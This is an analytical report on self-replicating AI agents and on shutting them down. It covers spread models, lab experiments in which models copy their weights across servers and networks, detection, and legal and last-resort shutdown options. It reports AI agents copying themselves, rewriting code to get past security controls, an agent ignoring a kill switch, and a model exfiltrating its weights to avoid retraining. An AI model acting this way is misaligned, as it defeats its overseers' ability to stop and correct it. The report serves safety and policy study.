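| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | About 10 |
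| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | None |

Stopping instances raises d, and fixing the weaknesses that let copies spread lowers b. Withdrawing the model would reduce s to zero. It would not remove the copies already running, but defenders who remove copies faster than they multiply would eventually eliminate them all. With public weights, s can fall if people lose interest or download sites delist the model, but it is unlikely to reach zero.

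With d at 0.2 and s at 0.1, claim 5 (no one can prevent a restart) is true and claim 4 (no one can stop all running copies) is false, because defenders repeatedly stop every copy. With d at 0.05, somebody can still stop any particular copy, but the defenders as a group never stop them all unless the copies die out early by chance. A single copy has an even chance of dying out along with all its descendants, but public weights let people keep trying until one launch survives.

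The longer a self-copying agent goes unnoticed, the longer it takes to remove. If nobody notices for ten weeks, one copy becomes about a thousand. Defenders who then start removing a fifth of the copies every day need roughly another ten weeks to get back to one.

Data on Mirai, malware that infected cameras and routers, suggest realistic values of d. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), 92 per cent of Mirai infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected customers, against 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers. At a constant removal rate, these figures correspond to d of about 0.18 and 0.10 per day. If b is 0.1, the number of copies would halve about every nine days with quarantine and barely change without it. Restarting a device removed Mirai, though, and malware that survives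 a restart would last longer.

A few long-lived copies can also raise the average lifetime far above that of a typical copy. If defenders remove 90% of copies in two days but take a hundred days to remove the rest, which sit on machines that nobody looks after, the average lifetime is 11.8 days, and with b at 0.1 the number of copies grows. Shortening the two days to one would still leave the average above ten days. Finding the neglected machines in thirty days instead of a hundred would cut it to under five. METR judged in 2024 that agents spread over many small hidden clusters of machines would be hard to find, which implies that some copies would have very long lifetimes.

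### Copying onto servers

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research measured one part of b, the chance that an attempt to copy succeeds. They put an agent on one machine and told it to break into another and set up a working copy there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered when prompted.

Qwen3.6-27B, the model behind the bug-fixing agent, succeeded on a single A100 processor in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task (33 per cent). It refused in another 11, so it succeeded in 27 per cent of all runs. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

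The 81 per cent figure is a less direct measure of self-copying than the 33 per cent, because Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger open-weight model, rather than itself. When Air and colleagues tested that Qwen model as the attacker, it succeeded in only 19 per cent of runs. A chain of copies started by Opus 4.6 would therefore continue at Qwen's lower success rate from the second generation on.

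Anthropic's models improved quickly at self-replication. Opus 4, released in May 2025, had a 6 per cent success rate, and Opus 4.6 followed nine months later. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this improvement the new part of the study. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target machine in all 37 of its runs but got a model working there in only 6. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in but much better at installing inference software and getting it to run, which is ordinary work for a system administrator.

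To find out whether a copy could make further copies, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. It copied itself to the American machine, the American copy then copied itself to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy to the Indian machine. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

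This was a single completed chain, so it doesn't give a success rate. In a separate series with the 122-billion-parameter model, each attempt started from a copy that an earlier agent had installed. Of these attempts, 9 per cent succeeded at the second step and 6 per cent at the third.

At 54 minutes per copy, each copy would make about 27 more a day (b ≈ 27), and defenders would have to remove copies within the hour. This estimate is far too high for the open internet, because the researchers had prepared the next target and told each copy where it was. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers that have a suitable GPU, are reachable from outside and are weak enough to break into. If so, b would depend largely on that search, which they did not test.

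In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the old machine to the new one. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did so most often. Removing a model from download sites would hinder agents that download the weights, so delisting might lower b a little as well as s. It would not affect agents that copy the weights directly.

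### Spreading through a network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an AI agent could spread through an office network. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into the network and left it alone for seven days.

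On average, the agent gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. Copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most. The agents used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 GPU. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to copies on machines with one.

Growing from one copy to about 21 in a week is an average growth rate of 0.44 a day, more than four times the illustrative b. To stop growth at that rate, defenders would have to remove copies within a little over two days on average. Nobody removed copies in this experiment.

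The agents often failed. In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplies the success rates of the separate steps and gets about 37 per cent for a complete attack. He notes that the researchers supplied ready-made tools for the copying steps. But copies could return to machines that had resisted earlier attempts, so a low success rate protects a network only if somebody notices the failures. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 per cent after two attempts and 75 per cent after three.

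Defenders could neutralise this kind of agent by switching off every infected machine with a GPU, because the other copies would have nowhere to send their queries. Machines with GPUs are a sensible place to start, since they are fewer and more valuable than the rest. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the agent has no single point of failure and that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise it. Their claim does hold for any small group of machines chosen at random, and the surviving copies could reinfect a machine that its owner had cleaned but not repaired.

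Repairs also do less to stop these agents than they did to stop older worms. A worm such as WannaCry depends on a fixed set of weaknesses and can't infect a machine where those have been repaired. The Toronto agent looked for whatever weakness each machine had. It used published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. Repairing one weakness lowers b, but not to zero.

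Several times, an agent rewrote part of its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get past security controls on the machine. The researchers had expected that an agent could tamper with any protection inside a machine it controlled, so they enforced the isolation from outside, on the computers that hosted the virtual machines. This is also a reason to stop an agent through the cloud company's controls rather than through a program on the agent's own machine.

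### How soft the targets were

Both teams planted the weaknesses that their agents exploited. Each target in the Palisade tests had one easily exploited weakness, which gave access to login details for the whole machine. Real applications rarely expose such details. Neither test network had software to detect intruders. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive-security specialist, likened such environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results would look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

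The researchers largely accept this. Air and colleagues reply that the planted weaknesses belong to classes that turn up regularly in real software, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. They also cite other work in which open-weight models matched the best hosted ones on some hacking tasks. Guan and colleagues call the density of weak machines in their network artificial. They say they were testing whether an agent could reason its way through realistic individual weaknesses, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or avoid detection.

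The July attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can break into a real company, but it provides no evidence about copying. The two laboratory studies show that current open-weight models can copy themselves once they are in. The success rates in those studies probably overstate how often the models would succeed on a well-run network, and the studies can't be used to estimate d because nobody was defending against the models.

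### Cheap devices

Few servers on the internet have a suitable GPU, but millions of household devices are poorly protected. Anthropic's researchers investigated whether an agent could run on those devices instead.

In one experiment, the researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each and had at most 4 gigabytes of memory. Each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 600-token page would take about 25 minutes.

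In another experiment, researchers set up eight emulated Android devices on Google's cloud and left each one accessible without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, since its weights take up more than a terabyte. On each device it reached, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. No other open-weight model in the test completed these steps without GLM-5.2 directing it.

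Zhou and Freeman report that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps of copying themselves but make mistakes when combining them. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. Volný reports that its success rate at this set-up work rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when copies left notes for their successors. If this improvement carries over to complete copying, b would rise from one generation to the next even though the weights stay the same.

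Nobody has yet shown a model copying itself from one cheap device to another. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic itself stressed this. The models that can copy themselves are too large to run on these devices.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying models may be possible soon after. They based the forecast on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general benchmarks, and general ability may be a poor guide to whether a model can copy itself. Palisade's results give the forecast some support. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, while its successor, which has the same number of parameters, did so in 13 per cent of runs. In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune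 still described the danger as theoretical.

Even if the forecast comes true, running on these boxes would be slow and fragile. Anthropic estimates that, at the boxes' speed, preparing one new host would take the 9-billion-parameter model 28 to 51 hours and Gemma 71 to 150 hours. All 15 boxes have to keep working throughout, because each holds some of the model's layers. If boxes drop out as fast as Mirai infections disappeared without any notification, a group of 15 loses one about every 17 hours. Unless it can replace lost boxes quickly, Gemma would stop long before it finished its first copy. Longer-lasting malware would improve the chances of finishing a copy, as would a smaller model that needs fewer boxes.

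The total computing power would also be modest. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, with about two million devices, could run 133,000 instances of Gemma with the combined power of roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At Palisade's rental prices, anyone could hire 40 H100s for between $2,400 and $3,840 a day. Tom's Hardware is rightly unimpressed by the figure as a measure of how much work such a fleet could do. But the fleet would be harder to stop than 40 rented processors, because a cloud company can switch those off in a minute and nobody can do that to two million television boxes.

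Anthropic's main reply to the hardware objection is that an agent need not put the model on every device it infects. The Toronto agents already worked this way. Devices are also getting better, and TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips. Tom's Hardware is less worried by Anthropic's scenario than by ordinary malware that consults a model only when something unexpected happens. Such malware would spread faster, but it would depend on wherever the model runs, and defenders could look for that dependence.

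### Would anyone notice the weights?

O'Reilly's other objection was that every new copy would send 100 gigabytes across a company's network. The model that Opus 4.6 installed is 119 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-27B is about half as large, and smaller when compressed, but still far larger than ordinary malware.

Air and colleagues agree that a copying agent could in principle be detected, because it causes large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new inference processes and network scans. But they point out that companies working on AI move large models around all the time, and that their agents transferred and configured the models differently from run to run, which gives defenders no fixed pattern to match. They also argue that the agents would be too fast. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, while the median time for a company to detect an intrusion is ten days, according to the security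 firm Mandiant.

The comparison of speeds is the weakest part of this reply. Mandiant's median covers all intrusions, including those by people who hide carefully, and an attack that moves a hundred gigabytes within an hour should be easier to spot. But if companies did need ten days, an agent copying itself at the Toronto rate could go from one copy to about eighty in that time, given enough machines.

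The reply about legitimate traffic is stronger. It applies only to companies that use AI heavily, but those are also the companies with the GPUs this kind of agent needs. In an ordinary office, a sudden transfer of this size to a workstation would stand out if someone were monitoring the network.

People usually don't monitor the traffic of devices in their homes, such as television boxes, but the internet provider can see when a device that normally streams films starts sending gigabytes to its neighbours. According to TechRadar, Anthropic considers this an advantage for defenders, since an agent has to choose between spreading quickly and staying unnoticed. An agent that spreads faster raises both b and d in the formula.

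The agents described in the second section copy only their text files and call a hosted model, so they avoid the problem of size. But the forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that they depend more heavily on outside resources.

### Who launches the copies

In the Palisade and Toronto experiments, people told the agents to copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested only whether agents could do this, not whether they were inclined to, and they cite mixed evidence on inclination. AISI, the British institute, has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried it when given access to a group of servers and put under pressure in their work. In a study by Ryan Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents indicating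 that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, against 0.5 per cent otherwise. These scenarios were designed to bring out such behaviour and don't show how often it would occur in normal use.

It makes no difference to s whether a person or an agent launches the copy, and a person can do so even if the model has no unusual inclination to copy itself. Refusals don't reliably prevent copying. In Palisade's first round of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and went ahead in the other 47, and an operator can try again after a refusal.

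If its model is hosted, an agent acting on its own initiative would also have to get the weights out of the provider's servers and find hardware large enough to run them, or use a weaker public model instead.

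## Who can order a shutdown, and whom the order reaches

How quickly defenders can remove copies of an agent depends partly on the law. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine whenever its contract allows, but if it refuses, someone needs the legal power to force it to. Judges and police already use such powers against botnets. In 2026 two American lawmakers proposed a new power of this kind for AI.

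### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas), would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write rules for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system from running inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the system.

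Lieu and Moran don't define "shut down", but they list it separately from stopping inference and ending access, so a court might expect it to mean something more. But once a provider has stopped all inference and locked everyone out, the main step left is to delete the weights, which a company under an emergency DHS order would have to preserve. DHS would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but these are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the compulsory rules.

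The duty is therefore to stop instances. A company that complied fully would still have everything it needed to restart the model, because investigators need the same materials to study it afterwards.

The bill covers only systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" and, together with its affiliates, had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

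Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not have covered it before January 2027. DHS would update the definitions every year, so it could avoid this by treating all of a company's models as one technology.

The hosting condition puts a downloaded copy outside the bill. A hosted service and a programmatic interface both keep the weights on the company's machines, but a download doesn't, so publishing weights is probably not a "similar mechanism". Someone who runs a downloaded model at home also has no customers and no revenue from it. Many open-weight models would fail the computing test too. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s, which would cost roughly $5 million to $8 million at Palisade Research's rental prices.

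A company can meet the conditions without having trained the model. For example, DHS could order a cloud company to stop hosting somebody else's large open-weight model if the company earned $500 million a year from hosting it. The company's customers would lose access, but people running the model on their own hardware would still be able to use it.

The bill mainly addresses claim 2 of the five in the second section, that the developer cannot stop the agent. It would require the company to have a working switch for whatever runs on its own machines. Such switches can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch, got past several safeguards and stopped only when people intervened by hand. A reliable switch would also make claim 4, that no one can stop all running copies, false for a model hosted only by its developer.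 The bill does not address claims 1 and 5, since it neither withdraws a model nor prevents a restart from public weights.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. In a covered incident, a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

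Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. At the maximum penalty, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days, while the largest companies could keep defying the order for much longer. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Most legal orders also depend on the recipient's cooperation, but DHS would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

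Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 suspension. The bill's text doesn't clearly cover either event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which agents inside another company's network have left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model doesn't have the outside users that the hosting condition requires.

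The Fable 5 case fits even less well, because no covered incident had occurred. Amazon's researchers had shown that a person could get past the model's safeguards, but the model had not pursued a goal of its own, resisted a shutdown or killed anyone. The Commerce Department would probably have needed its export powers again.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it would lapse and have to be reintroduced.

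Other proposals give the power to judges or inspectors. Tom's Hardware describes a draft that Anthropic is promoting, under which independent evaluators would warn the Commerce Department of a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model's release, and no other agency could do so. Requiring a judge's approval makes the power harder for a government to misuse but slower to use. Under a plan by Representative Pramila Jayapal, which Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises, AI companies would need federal charters, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns themselves.

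### Copies that the developer doesn't control

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, explicitly addressed downloaded copies. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they started training any model that would take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Open-source developers complained that an early draft seemed to require them to switch off copies on other people's computers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, amended it, and the final version limited a full shutdown to training and to the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

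Lieu and Moran's bill sets no such limit. It refers to stopping inference of a company's system without specifying on whose machines. If a company hosts a large model and also publishes its weights, a strict official could read this as a duty to stop every copy in the world. Nobody could comply, so the company's only safe course would be not to publish the weights. DHS is more likely to adopt a limit like California's, because when it revises the definitions it would have to consider how companies make their weights available.

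SB 1047 would also have reached companies that rent out computers. The operator of a large cluster would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines that customer used. This would have applied no matter who made the model, so in this respect the bill went further than the Kill Switch Act. A customer renting one A100 to run Qwen3.6-27B would still have been far below the threshold. Newsom raised a similar objection, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report incidents, but has no shutdown duty.

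The European Union's AI Act already contains powers of "withdrawal" and "recall", but neither term means what withdrawing a model means in the first section. Article 3 defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from being offered on the market, which is closer to delisting. Recall applies to systems that deployers (the people and organisations using them) already have, and covers any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Because both definitions concern the aim of a measure, a provider could comply without getting every copy back.

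Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but Article 93 applies the terms to models without explaining how anyone would recall one.

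The provider of a hosted model can close access to it in Europe. Public weights are harder to withdraw because anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy. The provider could delist the model and write to the business customers it knows. That might be all the Commission could reasonably demand, even if thousands of copies still worked. National authorities can act separately against businesses that build the model into products in Europe, which would end much of its open commercial use there. The Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use AI privately.

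To reach people who hold copies of a model, lawmakers would have to impose duties on them directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would do this. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would prohibit people from developing, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system. A new federal department could order dangerous systems disconnected or made inoperative, and individuals with no tie to an AI company could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would also pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department had its rules in place. Both the House and Senate versions are in committee.

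A ban on possessing the model would deter many people and give every lawful host a reason to refuse it, but police would still have to find copies that each fit on one disk. Britain and the United States have banned the possession of child sexual abuse images for more than thirty years, and people there still share them.

### Courts, police and sanctions

Most orders to stop a running agent would come under older laws, addressed to whoever controls its machine, connection, accounts or money. An agent can't be a defendant, so the victim has to sue the operator, which American courts allow even when the operator's name is unknown. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed "John Does" who ran a botnet called Waledac, and a federal judge in Virginia ordered the company that manages .com addresses to disable 277 of them before the operators had heard of the case.

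Police with a warrant can seize a machine, and sometimes, as in the PlugX operation, a court lets them delete software from other people's computers. Sanctions authorities can act without a trial. When the US Treasury puts a person or company on its sanctions list, American banks and cloud companies must stop dealing with them, and many foreign ones do too because they need access to dollars.

Stopping an agent is much harder when its owner, host and victim are in different countries. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's owner lives in Brazil and rents the machine in Singapore, and the agent destroys the files of a company in Germany. A German court can order German internet providers to block the machine's address. This protects people in Germany, but the agent keeps working elsewhere. To have the machine seized, German prosecutors have to ask Singapore for legal assistance, which often takes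 months, and Singapore may refuse if the conduct isn't a crime there.

The German company might get further by writing to the cloud company, which can close the account the same day if its contract forbids attacks. No foreign court can give the cloud company an order that fast. The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty from 2001, requires its members to staff a contact point at all hours and to preserve data quickly at one another's request. Preserving data helps identify the owner later but doesn't stop the running process.

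A country can sometimes act alone because a company it regulates controls something the agent needs. Verisign, which manages .com, is in Virginia, so an American court can order it to take away any .com address, wherever the owner lives. This power is little use against an agent that has no domain name, runs its own model and rents from a host that ignores complaints. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a Russian hosting company that served ransomware gangs. Aeza moved part of its network to a British front company, which the Treasury sanctioned in November.

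If an agent has copied itself to ten countries, authorities need an order in each. The authorities who shut down the Emotet botnet's servers prepared in eight countries and acted together. Without such preparation, copies survive longest in the country that acts last, and by the previous section's calculation, a few long-lived copies can be enough to keep the total growing.

### Knowing whom to ask

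Before a government asks another for help with a cyberattack, it has to decide whether that government is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) tested how officials might handle this, in exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government. In four sessions of about two hours each, starting in spring 2025, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody could tell who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

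The players' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought it essential to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government can't mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could prevent the right response.

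Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. Players also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the robots would be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines in case an attacker took over the software. All four groups wanted international cooperation that included China, and players thought it would help to set up a private channel to Beijing before any crisis.

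The exercises are weak evidence about whether a shutdown would work, because Smith and colleagues wrote the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former officials. The finding about attribution is more convincing, since it concerns how people decide. The Hugging Face attack supports part of that finding. Only OpenAI could end the agents' processes, and nobody could have asked it to without knowing that the agents were running on its computers.

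### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, if AI agents had already spread everywhere.

| Measure | What it would depend on | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | Enough warheads, poorly shielded computers, and other nuclear powers not retaliating | May not be viable; very unlikely to meet every condition |
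| Shutting down the internet | Control of many organisations in several countries at once, and an AI that could not find other routes | Would slow or contain the AI but not remove it; physically disconnecting everything is infeasible |
| Specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI or delete it | Programs strong enough to win that also stay under human control | Relatively more likely to work, but speculative and risky |

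The nuclear option fails partly because it would take so many explosions. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take 50 to 100, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse would also damage the power grid that people need to fight back.

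Shutting down the internet would hurt hospitals, banks and power companies. The most practical method would target the system for looking up domain names. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its root servers. But other computers store copies of its records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and a capable AI might not need domain names. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than a thousand exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. With either method, people would then have to find the remaining copies of the AI without using the internet.

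One type of AI program would spread and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and the other would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer doubts that a program can be independent enough to defeat the rogue AI and still remain under control, although its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power.

Vermeer deliberately chose an extreme case. He leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. His review therefore shows how bad the options are once people have lost track of the machines, but not that ordinary methods would fail before then. He concludes that governments should agree on joint responses before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one.

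### Losing the ability to act

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that governments might decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the means to do it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. He assumes governments would restrain AI by limiting the computing power anyone may use for training, keeping large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, and having rival states check on one another.

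Barnett identifies 15 developments that would undermine such a system. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. For example, chips may spread to places nobody tracks, or companies may come to depend on AI so heavily that restraint becomes unpopular. Training also takes less computing power over time, and he cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at a factor of 3, a model that takes 10,000 processors to train today would take about 120 in four years, and a limit on large training runs would no longer cover it.

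The part that concerns shutdown has three stages. As described earlier, the first is that nobody can verify the deletion of a dangerous model, and the second is that its weights may then become public. The third is that the model may also be able to obtain computers, copy itself and adapt to attempts to stop it, in which case shutting it down "could prove extraordinarily difficult". Barnett rates all three as almost impossible to reverse.

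The claim that training can lead to public weights that anyone can run is well supported. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so holding one in memory takes at least thirteen H100 processors. The draft international agreement on which Barnett bases his system would leave groups of up to 16 processors unmonitored, so a machine room could run such a model undetected unless states also monitored smaller groups.

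The step from public weights to agents that nobody can stop is weaker. Claim 5, that no one can prevent a restart, doesn't imply claim 4, that no one can stop all running copies. Claim 4 depends on how fast copies appear and how long they last. Barnett cites METR as evidence for the agents' abilities, but METR's 2024 analysis was a judgement about future systems. He cites Vermeer's review as evidence that even extreme countermeasures might fail, but it leaves out the local measures that would matter most early on. Together, these sources support calling a shutdown "extraordinarily difficult" once an agent has spread to machines nobody can find, but they don't show that a public model would reach that point.

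He recommends that new AI chips report their location and that small buyers rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. More agents would then run on machines whose owners obey court orders. These measures would do little about a model that runs on a graphics card people already own, and open models of that size are improving.

Qwen3.6-27B fits on one graphics card and has copied itself from machine to machine in a test, though nobody has shown that it could cause a catastrophe. Barnett acknowledges that some self-copying models might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. He still favors acting early because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it, so governments may learn that a model was too dangerous to release only after its weights are public.
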